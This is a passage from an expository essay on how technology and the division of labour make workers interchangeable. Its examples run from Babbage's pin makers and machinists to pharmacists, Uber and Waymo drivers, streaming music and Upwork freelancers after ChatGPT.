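The labour for the pins cost just under 13 pence. If the man who tinned them had done every step at the same speed and for his usual pay, it would have cost 46 pence. The three best-paid men were needed for only 27 minutes, while fixing the heads and papering the pins took four-fifths of the time.

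Babbage assumed that wages measured skill, which is doubtful because most of the low-paid workers were women and children. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, notes that people often class very complex work as unskilled because those who do it have low status. Part of the employer's saving may therefore have come from paying women less for equally difficult work rather than from using less skilled labour, though the amount saved was the same.

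Dividing the work doesn't in itself lower skilled workers' hourly pay. The tinner still earned 72 pence a day, but the employer needed very little of his time. In the boat inspection example, each inspector had to do every task that the machine didn't, so the employer could not save money by dividing the work.

Babbage expected pay for the simpler steps of a trade to fall as more people entered them. Many trades required an apprenticeship of five or seven years, but a child could learn a single step quickly and start earning early. More parents would therefore choose that work for their children, and wages would "soon fall".

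Babbage thought the same principle applied to mental work. During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables. He got the idea of manufacturing them like pins after opening Smith's book in a shop. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight competent ones turned them into numbers. Between sixty and eighty others did the rest, using only addition and subtraction. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. Babbage remarked that such labour was always cheap, and he hoped that a calculating engine would eventually replace it.

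### Hand labour and machine labour

In the 1890s the US Commissioner of Labor compared hand and machine methods for making hundreds of products, at the request of Congress. His agents visited very modern factories and recorded every step in making, for example, 100 pairs of men's lace shoes, including each worker's job title and the time they took. The agents then looked for people who still made the same article by hand, or remembered doing so. One of the hand methods dated from 1813.

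Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, matched 4,398 operations across the two methods and used job titles to judge skill. Craft workers needed long training or an apprenticeship, while operatives needed little or none. In about 36% of the operations, the factory gave more of the work to less skilled people than the hand workshop had. Craft workers lost ground even in operations where the factory used no steam or water power:

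| | Craft workers' share of the time, by hand | Craft workers' share, in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Operations the factory powered | 44% | 8% |
| Operations it did not power | 42% | 18% |

Owners presumably installed machines where they expected a profit, so a simple comparison could give a wrong estimate of their effect. To avoid this problem, a specialist in the history of technology judged which kinds of action a machine could have performed by 1900, which included cutting and sewing but not overseeing or finishing. Atack and colleagues used these judgements to estimate that powered machinery explains only 16% of the deskilling.

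The division of labour seems to have mattered more. The average hand worker performed nearly half of the operations needed to make a product, compared with 9% for the average factory worker. This difference accounts for about 46% of the deskilling, although Atack and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it was the cause.

Babbage's principle probably explains much of this result. A shoemaker working alone cut out the linings as well as doing the harder steps, so the study counted cutting linings as skilled work. When a factory gave that step to an operative, the study counted it as deskilled, even if it had never been difficult. Some of the change therefore came from factories no longer paying shoemakers for easy work.

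Factories saved time as well as wages, since an operation took on average only 17% as long as it did by hand. The government's agents didn't record what happened to the shoemakers afterwards, but some other craftsmen did very badly. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) cites historians who found that factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving in Britain after 1815. Early factory workers earned extremely little, and it took five decades for working-class living standards to start rising.

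The lower cost was reason enough for an owner to adopt the factory system. Researchers can no longer check particular owners' motives, because Congress later ordered the destruction of the survey forms, which contained the firms' names.

### Braverman and the question of control

In 1974 Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that employers wanted control as well as lower costs. A craftsman who understands the whole job can decide how fast to work and argue with the manager about how to do it. If managers do the planning and give the worker only a few set movements to perform, they can set the pace and replace anyone who objects.

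The management writer Frederick Winslow Taylor had described such a system with approval in 1911. Managers planned each man's work at least a day ahead and usually gave him written instructions. Braverman thought the growth of office work partly reflected the transfer of planning from the shop floor to the office, so he didn't accept it as proof that skills were rising.

If Braverman was right, some employers would simplify a job even if doing so reduced output. Firms in Stole and Zwiebel's model have a motive to do this, but firms in Fukui and colleagues' model don't. We can't tell from nineteenth-century factories whether employers had this motive, because factory methods raised output so much that firms in either model would have adopted them.

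Braverman's claim that work in general was losing skill has not held up well. Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, compared it with the rival view that mechanisation tends to raise skill, and complained that few large-sample studies had addressed the question properly. Later evidence mostly favours the rival view, and Adler concludes that studies with independent measures of skill find a modest rise.

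In American manufacturing, the share of craft workers fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910, while the shares of office staff and operatives grew. Katz and Margo's *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* finds that in the economy as a whole, the share of low-skill jobs fell, the share of middle-skill jobs held steady, and the share of high-skill jobs grew. The growth in office staff fits Braverman's picture of planning moving to the office, but the economy-wide figures don't fit a general loss of skill.

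Factories also created new trades. Autor points out that there were no electricians before industry and households used electricity, and no skilled machinists before the machines existed. But the people who filled these jobs were often not the ones who had lost the old ones, and some jobs, such as electrician, came two generations too late to help handloom weavers.

A rising average can also hide losses among people who have already trained. Naked Capitalism's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019) suggests that the market value of production workers' skills may have fallen, even though many workers had spent years in low-paid apprenticeships. If so, growing inequality may come partly from lower pay for some skills, and telling workers to get more training may not be enough.

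### The machinist and the tape

Machinists cut metal parts on lathes and milling machines, and a good one knows how fast and how deep to cut. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate this work. With record-playback, a machinist made one part while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer described the part in numbers, and the machine followed the coded instructions.

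In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble asks why American industry preferred the second method, numerical control. According to Noble, the US Air Force and MIT developed it between 1949 and 1959. The military spent $62 million on development alone, and the result performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. Noble argues that industry preferred it because it let managers move control of production from the shop floor, where the unions were strong, to an office.

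Noble's best evidence concerns record-playback, the method that lost. In 1946 General Electric had the largest strike in its history, which Noble connects with the replacement of machinists by less skilled workers. Managers then considered record-playback defective because a machinist still had to make the recording. It would have made copies cheap, but machinists would have remained a bottleneck because each new part would have required their skill.

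Numerical control needed programmers instead, and its developers underestimated how hard the programmers' job would be. They didn't realise how much machinists knew but had never written down. Manufacturers eventually adopted a digital form of record-playback, which suggests that the idea was workable, though perhaps not with the electronics of the 1940s.

The firms appear to have picked a tool that needed less skill even though it cost more and worked no better. Because the Air Force was paying, that choice is weak evidence of what employers would have given up for more control. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books in December 1984, the journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's *Forces of Production*, pointed out that companies at first used the machines only when the Air Force subsidised them. The Air Force also had a technical reason to want programs, since a recording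 can repeat only what a machinist can already do by hand, and aircraft need parts with complicated curves. The managers' complaint about record-playback is better evidence of intent than the cost of the machines.

The other party to the exchange was B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, a Michigan company. Kuttner argued that numerical control had spread because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, while larger batches justified building a special machine and smaller ones could still be made profitably by skilled hand work. This explains why a workshop would want a machine it could easily set up for a new part, but not why it would prefer a program to a recording, since record-playback might have suited the same batches.

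Kuttner's evidence on skill is a bigger problem for Noble. Kuttner had never seen a workshop adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, because someone had to work out how to remove the metal before the machine could do it. He conceded that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but considered them unusual. By his account, about 90% of the machines were in job shops, which fill small orders for other firms and mostly have fewer than fifty employees.

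Fallows doubted this figure. A 1983 survey had found that plants with more than a hundred employees owned 60% of the numerically controlled machines, though the smallest plants' share was growing. So there may have been many more workplaces like the aerospace factories than Kuttner thought.

Kuttner also quoted the operator of one job shop, who recommended giving the new equipment to "an average guy" so that the others would think they could use it too, which he called "creating a little competition out there". The operator welcomed the prospect of more workers being able to do the same job, although Kuttner saw nothing sinister in the advice and the operator may only have wanted to overcome his staff's reluctance.

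Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity*, an article in a radical left-wing science magazine, places less emphasis on control than Noble did. It argues that firms introduce new technology mainly to raise profits by making workers more productive. Later evidence is compatible with that argument. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2025) studied the spread of computer-controlled machine tools between 1970 and 2007 and found that the industries most exposed to them raised output per worker and cut production jobs.

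The machines also created skilled work, because they need highly skilled people to install, program and repair them, according to NBER's *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation*, a summary of an earlier version of the same research. An employer could give the programming to machinists or to a separate office, and the law sometimes influenced the choice. Noble contrasts the United States with Norway, where workers' rights laws required collaboration when factories introduced computerised tools. This makes it hard to generalise about machinists' pay. Machinists who learned to program may have done well, but those who only loaded and watched the machine became much easier to replace.

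### How pharmacists became interchangeable

Many American pharmacists in the 1960s owned their shops, mixed some medicines and knew their customers. *A Most Egalitarian Profession* (Goldin and Katz, 2016) describes three changes that made one pharmacist a close substitute for another. Drug companies supplied more medicines ready-made, so a particular pharmacist's talents mattered less. Computer systems and insurers' records let any pharmacist see a customer's prescriptions, even those from another shop. Chain stores and hospitals replaced independent pharmacies as the main employers. Independents employed more than 75% of pharmacists in the late 1950s and 14% in 2009.

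| | 1970 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed pharmacists | 35% | 4% |
| Women's median full-time earnings, as a share of men's | 66% | 92% |
| Male pharmacists' earnings compared with similar male graduates' | 5% higher | 47% higher |

Pharmacists did lose some of the advantages that had let individuals earn more than their peers. In 1970 an owner earned about 17% more than an employee who worked the same hours, but by 2010 that premium had disappeared. Experience also raises pay less than in law or medicine, presumably because a new pharmacist can soon do the job almost as well as an older one. Among occupations that paid more than $60,000 a year in 2011, pharmacy had the narrowest spread of wages.

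Being interchangeable also had benefits. If a colleague can easily take over a customer, an employer loses little by letting someone work part-time. Women in pharmacy no longer earn less per hour for working part-time, whereas among college graduates in general, part-time women earn about 18% less per hour. This helps explain why women's earnings in pharmacy came so close to men's.

Pharmacists' median pay also rose between 1999 and 2013 relative to that of 39 out of 40 other health occupations. They went from earning 13% less than optometrists to earning 18% more.

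Goldin and Katz attribute these changes in pharmacy to technology and the structure of the industry. Chains such as Walmart and Costco grew because large shops had lower costs across retailing. Drug companies and insurers had their own reasons for wanting standard products and shared records. The chains would certainly have liked to hire pharmacists cheaply, but nobody seems to have planned the changes with pharmacists' pay in mind.

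### Why their pay held up

Pharmacists became interchangeable with one another, but a chain still had to hire a licensed pharmacist rather than a shop assistant. The required training also grew longer, from two years in 1907 to five in 1960 and six for everyone who graduated after 2005. An extra year of study would justify somewhat higher pay, but hardly a rise from 5% to 47% above what other graduates earned.

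Goldin and Katz say licensing requirements don't appear to have caused the changes in the profession. They attribute the rise in pay to demand, which grew as the population aged, doctors prescribed more drugs for chronic illnesses, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to cover prescriptions. The annual number of pharmacy degrees rose by 58% between 2000 and 2010, but apparently not enough to meet this demand.

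Licensing may still have played a part. It can explain why higher demand raised pay instead of bringing a rush of newcomers, though not why pay started to rise, since the licensing rules were there all along. In the example of the tool and the skilled worker, a better tool raised the worker's fee only while the skill stayed scarce. If people could have qualified as pharmacists in two weeks, the extra prescriptions would probably have created many more jobs at ordinary pay.

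A shortage of qualified people can also strengthen workers' bargaining position. About 45% of pharmacists in shops report being the only one on duty, so a shop that loses its pharmacist may have to find another before it can dispense anything. The pharmacist can take the same standard skills to a competing chain, just as the McDonald's cook could go to Burger King.

Interchangeable work therefore becomes cheap only if outsiders can also enter it. The women who fixed heads on pins were as interchangeable as pharmacists, but their employer could replace them with almost anyone. The ten boat inspectors were interchangeable from the start but were well paid until the scanner enabled the mechanics to do inspections too.

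But a licence only slows entry. Goldin and Katz's pay comparisons end in 2013, and by 2010 eighteen new pharmacy schools had opened but had not yet awarded any degrees. If graduates came to outnumber new jobs, pharmacists' pay could fall even if every licensing rule stayed in force. Licensing rules can also stop protecting a trade without being repealed, as happened to taxi drivers when ride-hailing apps let people without taxi licences carry passengers.

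## How do platforms make the people who work through them interchangeable?

A platform is a business that connects buyers and sellers and sets the terms on which they deal. It makes workers interchangeable by taking over whatever used to distinguish them. Taxi drivers used to differ in how well they knew the streets, how many regular customers they had and how well they could guess where the next passenger would be. On a ride-hailing app such as Uber, software handles most of the navigation and the search for passengers, and the driver supplies a car and time. In the United States, this lowered the earnings of many existing drivers, though not in every city.

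### Open entry and a standard trip

Uber first made it easier to become a driver. Los Angeles, Chicago and many other large American cities limited the number of taxis, but the limits didn't cover Uber's drivers, who used their own cars. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) used tax records to count self-employed drivers in *Driving the Gig Economy*. The number more than tripled between 2013 and 2016, and by 2019 it was more than six times its 2013 level. Passengers had more cars available, and the limits on taxis no longer protected taxi drivers from competition.

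Uber's app also turned a ride into a standard product. The passenger enters a destination, sees a price and pays through the app, so the trip is much the same whoever drives. This helps visitors who would otherwise worry about paying too much, but it leaves a good driver with little to charge extra for. Uber does sell premium rides, but they differ from ordinary ones mostly in the car.

### Supplying the missing skill

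London's cabs show how much skill a tool can replace. To drive a black cab, a candidate must pass "the Knowledge", an examination on about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross. In the oral tests, an examiner names two places and the candidate recites the route between them. Most candidates need three or four years to prepare. Minicab drivers, whom passengers must book in advance, don't have to pass it. Before satellite navigation, passengers therefore had a good reason to prefer a black cab. Now a new minicab driver with satellite navigation can follow a reasonable route on the first day, and an app makes booking a minicab almost as quick as hailing a cab.

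Only black cabs may pick up passengers who hail them in the street, so the examination still protects part of the trade. For booked trips, passengers can choose from many more drivers, and cab drivers have lost much of the advantage they studied for. It is hard to call this a plan to make their skill cheap, because the US military built the satellites that most navigation devices first relied on, and Uber came to London only in 2012, when many phones could already give directions.

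Software can also supply the skill of finding passengers. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied an AI system that predicts demand and suggests where an empty taxi should go. Its developer gave it to about 500 taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, for most of December 2019. These drivers spent more than half their working time looking for passengers.

Kanazawa and colleagues compared each driver's searches for passengers with the same driver's other searches, allowing for the district and the hour, and found that the system cut search time by about 5%. Searches were still longer on average with the system on (15.6 minutes, against 11.7 with it off), because drivers tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce.

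The suggestions cut search time by 7.4% for the least skilled third of drivers and 6.1% for the middle third, but hardly changed it for the best third. This narrowed the gap between the best and weakest thirds by about 14%. The best drivers followed the suggestions about as often as the others, so they probably gained little because they already knew most of the advice, rather than because they ignored it.

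The effect was small in practice. Weaker drivers saved about a minute per search, and 61% of the drivers never tried the system. If every taxi in Yokohama used it, drivers might compete for the same passengers.

The system probably didn't lower anyone's pay during the trial, because most taxis charged the same fares, drivers kept a fixed share of them, and Japan didn't yet allow ride-hailing apps. The study has no data on earnings, however. Kawaguchi suggests in AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* that employers may start hiring for other qualities, such as communication skills. If so, drivers who are good at finding passengers could lose their advantage without getting worse at it.

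### Ratings, matching and fares

Ratings also give passengers a reason to trust a driver they have never met, but the platform owns the ratings, so a driver who has earned thousands of good ones on Uber has to start again on a competing app. *Laws of Tech* describes the same conflict in illegal online markets, where sellers wanted to carry their reputations from one market to another. Several markets shared their listings with an outside search engine while they were small, then neglected or withdrew that access, presumably to make it harder for sellers to leave.

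Matching by algorithm takes away the driver's regular customers. A taxi driver could give a satisfied passenger a phone number, but Uber's software normally sends a driver who is nearby. Passengers find a car more quickly, and drivers may spend less time without a passenger. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017) cites research showing that Uber drivers have a passenger on board for more of their working time than taxi drivers do. But if a driver stops working, the platform can send the next passenger someone else within minutes, so in Fukui and colleagues' terms it has an excellent outside option.

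The platform then sets, or at least shapes, the fare. Taxi drivers rarely chose their own fares either, but cities usually set them, and a city might want drivers to earn a decent living. Uber has an interest in paying drivers only what it takes to keep enough cars on the road. Passengers have gained a great deal from this. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers' surplus from Uber's basic American service was $6.8 billion in 2015.

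The platforms seem to be keeping a growing share of what riders pay. Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, found that Uber's median price rose by 10.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $18.01, while its average fee per trip rose by 14.0%, to $5.30. At Lyft, its main American competitor, the price rose by 7.1% and the fee by 26.4%. But both companies sold more premium rides and their insurance costs fell, so the higher fees are not clear evidence that drivers' bargaining position got worse.

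### What happened to existing taxi drivers

Uber reached different cities in different years, so researchers can compare cities that already had it with cities that didn't. Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, found that after Uber arrived, existing taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% relative to those of drivers elsewhere, with no significant change in how much they worked. Comparing taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers, whom Uber didn't affect, gave similar results.

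The working paper from the previous year, which used census surveys covering the 50 largest metropolitan areas, shows where the evidence was weak. Hourly earnings fell by up to 10% among drivers who worked for an employer. Self-employed drivers' hourly earnings rose by an estimated 10% or so, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero or negative. The estimates for employment were positive but also imprecise.

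Abraham and colleagues object that these surveys can't follow the people who were already driving before Uber arrived. In 2010 the American taxi and limousine industry had about 163,000 self-employed drivers and 42,000 employees, so a study of employees leaves out most of the trade. Including the self-employed mixes existing drivers with people who joined Uber. They instead used tax records to follow the existing drivers individually. The table shows their estimates for four years after Uber's arrival, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Low earners made less than $12,000 a year from driving in 2010, and high earners made at least that much.

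| | Cities with no limit on taxis | Cities with a limit, except New York | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance that a low earner quits in a given year | 6.6 points | about 4.4 points | about 1.3 points |
| Low earners' annual earnings | down about $600 | little change | up somewhat |
| High earners' annual earnings | down about $1,200 | down about $400 | up somewhat |

In cities without a limit, the high earners lost the equivalent of almost 7% of their 2010 earnings. They were no more likely to quit than before, perhaps because driving was their main job. They may also have worked harder. Expense claims suggest that existing drivers in these cities drove about 80 more miles a week, though Abraham and colleagues regard this measure as crude.

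New York had much stricter rules for Uber's drivers, so fewer people joined. Drivers needed a city licence, which required a 24-hour course, an exam, a drug test and a medical examination, and their cars needed commercial licences. This fits the experience of pharmacists, whose pay rose with demand while outsiders couldn't easily enter. But New York is only one city, and its taxi trade is unusual in other ways.

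The other cities with limits are harder to explain, because new drivers joined there at least as quickly as in cities without limits, yet existing drivers lost less. Perhaps the limits had mainly benefited the owners of taxi permits. Drivers who rented permits may have paid less rent once Uber made permits less valuable. The owners lost heavily, and Quartz notes that drivers who had borrowed against their permits ended up owing more than the permits were worth. Annual earnings from driving wouldn't fully show such a loss.

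### Extra work and flexible hours

Platforms also give people work they wouldn't otherwise have. Before Uber reached a city, workers who lost their jobs rarely turned to driving. Abraham and colleagues estimate that losing a job raised the chance of becoming a driver by 23% of the average entry rate one year after Uber arrived, and by 79% of it after four years. Women made up 15% of new drivers in 2013 and 25% in 2016.

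New drivers' average income from driving, after expenses, fell from $7,190 in 2011 to $2,110 in 2016. But many drove only occasionally, and the share who also had a job with an employer at some point in the year rose from about half in 2013 to three-quarters in 2016. The fall is therefore better evidence of how people used the platform than of hourly pay.

Many drivers say they value the freedom to choose their hours. In a 2014 survey of 601 Uber drivers by Jonathan Hall, who worked for Uber, and the economist Alan Krueger, 87% said they drove partly to be their own boss and set their own schedule, and 91% wanted to earn more. Drivers' behaviour is better evidence. *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), by Keith Chen and colleagues, used Uber's records of when people chose to drive, and estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have under less flexible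 arrangements.

A driver can go home at any moment because another driver can take the next trip, but being so easily replaced also weakens the driver's bargaining power. Pharmacists can easily work part-time for a similar reason. This flexibility may suit people who drive for a few hours around another job, but full-time taxi drivers gained less from it because their hours were already fairly flexible.

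### What changes when nobody drives

In 2014 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told a technology conference that rides were expensive because the passenger was also paying for "the other dude in the car". He expected driverless cars to make a ride cheaper than owning a car. His remark is unusually direct evidence that a platform wanted to spend less on its workers, though by replacing them rather than finding more of them. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now leads the field in America.

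By November 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars and provided more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) cites YipitData's estimate that robotaxis took 15% of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. But many longer journeys are still left to human drivers, because Waymo paused freeway trips in every city after California banned it from freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

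A driverless car is a substitute for the driver, so cheaper robotaxis should reduce demand for drivers unless they attract enough new passengers to ride-hailing. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) found that Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate among riders who adopted Waymo as among those who never tried it. That suggests the adopters' Waymo trips were mostly additional, but the sample included only 268 adopters, and they were unusually frequent users.

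The evidence on drivers' earnings is mixed. In late 2025, drivers in five areas with robotaxis completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% fall nationally, according to Gridwise figures that Quartz reported. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Cut Into Rideshare Trips* adds that hourly pay fell by 3.7% in Los Angeles and 1.7% in San Francisco but rose by 1.8% nationally.

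Over a longer period, however, San Francisco's drivers did better. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. The median San Francisco passenger paid $16.95 in both, but the platform's median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. One explanation is that Uber and Lyft had to compete with Waymo for passengers and could no longer keep as much of the fare. That competition would help drivers as long as the platforms still needed them.

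The other cities don't fit this explanation well. The share of the fare that platforms kept fell by 28.7% in Atlanta, where passengers could book a Waymo only through Uber, but by 3.3% in Los Angeles, where Waymo competed directly. Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes. San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings might also have risen because drivers worked longer hours or because occasional drivers quit.

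Waymo creates a new problem for Uber because it isn't interchangeable the way drivers are. It can withdraw a whole fleet from Uber, not just one car, and offer passengers its own app. It plans to do this in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, when it will end its exclusive partnership with Uber. The hotel in the island example earned more with competing boats than with a single ferry owner, even one with lower costs. For the same reason, Uber might do better with many human drivers than with one company that can drive more cheaply. It would do best if several robotaxi companies competed to supply it. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are among those already carrying paying passengers.

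Replacing drivers also means paying for idle time. Uber drivers mostly bear the cost of waiting for passengers, while Waymo has to pay for its own empty cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California. A platform might therefore use robotaxis for steady demand and human drivers for busy evenings. UCLA Anderson Review describes research suggesting that drivers could benefit from such a mixed fleet, depending on how the platform assigns trips.

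Waymo still needs complements, such as cars and people to look after them. Honda and Waymo discussed a partnership, but the talks reportedly collapsed in 2018 because Honda wanted access to Waymo's software. *Laws of Tech* links this to carmakers' fear of becoming, like phone makers, suppliers of interchangeable hardware. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some of the people who now clean and service Waymo's cars are former drivers.

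### Composers, singers and Vocaloid

In one case from music, composers gained from a tool that replaced singers. A composer enters a melody and lyrics into Vocaloid, and the software produces the vocal from recordings of a human voice. Its best-known voice belongs to Hatsune Miku, a cartoon character that the Japanese company Crypton released in 2007, using recordings of the voice actress Saki Fujita.

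Composers once needed a singer to release a song with vocals, so singers controlled a bottleneck. Vocaloid's synthesized vocals let amateur composers publish a great many songs without finding or paying a singer. *Laws of Tech* interprets this as composers gaining at singers' expense. Singers can still record their own versions of a Vocaloid hit, but the composer no longer depends on them. Crypton controls the licensing of the Vocaloid character Hatsune Miku and doesn't have to share the income with a human star.

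This interpretation explains who gained bargaining power, but it doesn't show that singers earned less. Many of the songs came from amateurs who couldn't have hired a singer, so the software often replaced nobody. It may have created work for some singers. The composer Ayase, for example, became known for Vocaloid songs and then formed the successful duo Yoasobi with a human singer.

### Cheap tracks on streaming services

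A streaming service can make musicians interchangeable without replacing them. Someone who plays a list of quiet piano music while working may not notice a substitute, as they would if they had asked for a particular singer. The service chooses what goes on its own playlists, much as Uber chooses which driver to send, so it can save money by including tracks that cost it less.

Suppose a service takes 100 in subscriptions and pays 70 to the owners of the music, in proportion to listening. If a tenth of the listening moves to tracks that cost half as much, the service pays 63 for the other music and 3.5 for the cheap tracks, or 66.5 in total. Its margin rises from 30 to 33.5. Unlike Uber's passengers, listeners gain nothing from the lower cost unless the service cuts its price or they like the new tracks more.

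The journalist Liz Pelly described how Spotify filled some of its playlists in *The Ghosts in the Machine* (Harper's Magazine, 2025). According to former employees and internal messages, Spotify got background music on cheaper terms from firms that commissioned it, and encouraged its editors to put the tracks on playlists for moods and activities. Pelly writes that managers presented the programme to editors in 2017 as a way to help make the company profitable.

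Spotify denied to Pelly that it had encouraged editors to add the tracks. When similar accusations appeared in 2017, it said it had never created "fake" artists, that it paid royalties on everything in its playlists and that it didn't own the music. These statements are compatible with much of Pelly's account, since a company can pay royalties on music it doesn't own and still pay less for some tracks than others. Epidemic Sound, a Swedish firm that commissions music, says it pays its composers a fee in advance and shares streaming income equally with them.

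If Pelly's sources are right, Spotify meant to spend less on music, and their accounts are better evidence of intent than any about the Knowledge. But the loss would fall mainly on musicians who make similar background music and lose their places on the playlists. A composer who takes many commissions could do well. In 2024 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter identified one man, Johan Röhr, as the composer behind more than 650 artist names on Spotify. Listeners had played the tracks under those names about 15 billion times.

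## Has generative AI made skilled workers more interchangeable?

Clients probably treat freelance writers and translators as somewhat more interchangeable than they did before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the evidence is weaker than the best-known figures suggest. Among employees, pay has changed much less than hiring. The clearest change is that firms hire fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. That could mean almost anyone can now do the work, or that firms need fewer people to do it. For programmers, the evidence favours the second explanation.

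The idea that generative AI makes skilled workers more interchangeable comes from experiments, mostly from before 2025, in which AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. If two translators' work becomes more alike, a client has less reason to pay extra for the better one. Fukui and colleagues' model predicts a similar effect when an employer standardises a job. But the experiments measured what people could produce, and clients might keep choosing as they did before.

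### What predicts who gets hired on Upwork

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested the idea on Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. They followed 49,610 freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022 and counted their contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, about 2.26 million.

Clients can read a freelancer's profile before hiring. Siddiq and Zhang sorted its contents into self-presentation (title, description and listed skills), credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation (earlier contracts, ratings and written feedback) and price (the posted hourly rate). They call the first three "human capital signals".

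Most of this information is text. A language model turned each freelancer's self-presentation into a list of 384 numbers, and did the same for credentials and reputation. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which degrees or skills mattered. As a check, they matched each freelancer with the one whose self-presentation was most similar. The two worked in the same broad field 57.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for random pairs.

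Siddiq and Zhang then used these numbers, along with ratings, badges and prices, to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win in each quarter. The predictions explained about a third of the variation. They divided each prediction among the four kinds of information using Shapley values, a method from the theory of how partners should share a joint gain.

Suppose, to simplify, that a model predicts how many contracts a freelancer wins in a quarter from only a profile and a price. The average freelancer wins 2, and the model predicts 7 for one translator. It would predict 5 from the profile alone and 3 from the price alone. Adding the profile raises the prediction by 3 if it is added first (from 2 to 5) and by 4 if it is added after the price (from 3 to 7), so the profile contributes 3.5 on average. The price contributes 1.5 by the same method, and the two contributions add up to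 the full difference of 5 between this translator and the average. Siddiq and Zhang used four kinds of information, which gives 16 combinations, and fitted a model to each.

Finally, they compared how these contributions changed in more and less AI-exposed work after ChatGPT's release. Their exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model alone could cut the time needed by at least half. Translation scored 0.80, most writing 0.62, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. The table shows the estimated changes for translation relative to work that scored zero, such as audio production.

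| | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | down 7.0% | down 9.6% |
| Contribution of human capital signals | down 7.8% | down 10.1% |
| Contribution of price | up 1.1% | up 1.8% |
| Demand for freelancers with strong profiles, relative to weak ones | down 6.2% | down 10.3% |
| Demand for expensive freelancers, relative to cheap ones | down 3.2% | down 7.9% |

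The last two rows come from follow-up tests in which Siddiq and Zhang split the freelancers into halves, once by how much work their signals had brought them before ChatGPT and once by hourly rate. In both splits, the higher half had been winning more contracts but lost part of that lead in exposed work. The 3.2% figure is too imprecise to distinguish from no change, but the 7.9% figure for the final year is statistically significant.

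The paper's 7.9% is a gap in contracts between cheaper and more expensive freelancers. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes it as an increase in contracts won by cheaper freelancers, but contracts in work exposed to AI were falling overall, so cheaper freelancers may just have lost less work than expensive ones.

### Fewer orders or more similar workers?

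The fall in the contribution of human capital signals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand. When demand for translation fell by 7%, their total had to fall by about the same amount. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and put more weight on the fact that the contributions of self-presentation, credentials and reputation all fell about equally, while the contribution of price rose.

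But all three kinds of text also reveal what work a person does. Suppose clients ordered fewer translations but chose among translators exactly as before. Language degrees, feedback on past translations and profiles that mention translation would all predict fewer contracts. The model would record a fall in the contribution of all three kinds of text, even though good translators kept their full advantage over bad ones. An hourly rate reveals much less about someone's field, so little of the fall would appear in the contribution of price.

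An earlier trend probably doesn't fully explain the rise in price's contribution, which had moved only about a seventh as much before ChatGPT. The rise could also reflect expensive freelancers losing some of their lead across Upwork. If writers and translators charge less than average, that loss would raise price's contribution in their fields even if clients there had changed no more than clients elsewhere.

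The comparisons between halves are better evidence, because a general fall in orders should affect both. The shift away from expensive freelancers also counts against the idea that clients had begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality, since that would have moved work towards them.

These comparisons cover many freelancers but only 102 kinds of work, so something unrelated to AI that affected translation and writing could look like an effect of AI. Siddiq and Zhang checked for this by shuffling the exposure scores among the kinds of work 2,000 times. In about 35% of the shuffles, the estimated change in the gap between strong and weak profiles was at least as large as with the real scores. For the gap between expensive and cheap freelancers, the figure was 41%. For the final year, the figures were 17% and 12%. Only 0.5% of shuffles reproduced both of the final year's changes together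 in the predicted direction, which makes coincidence less likely.

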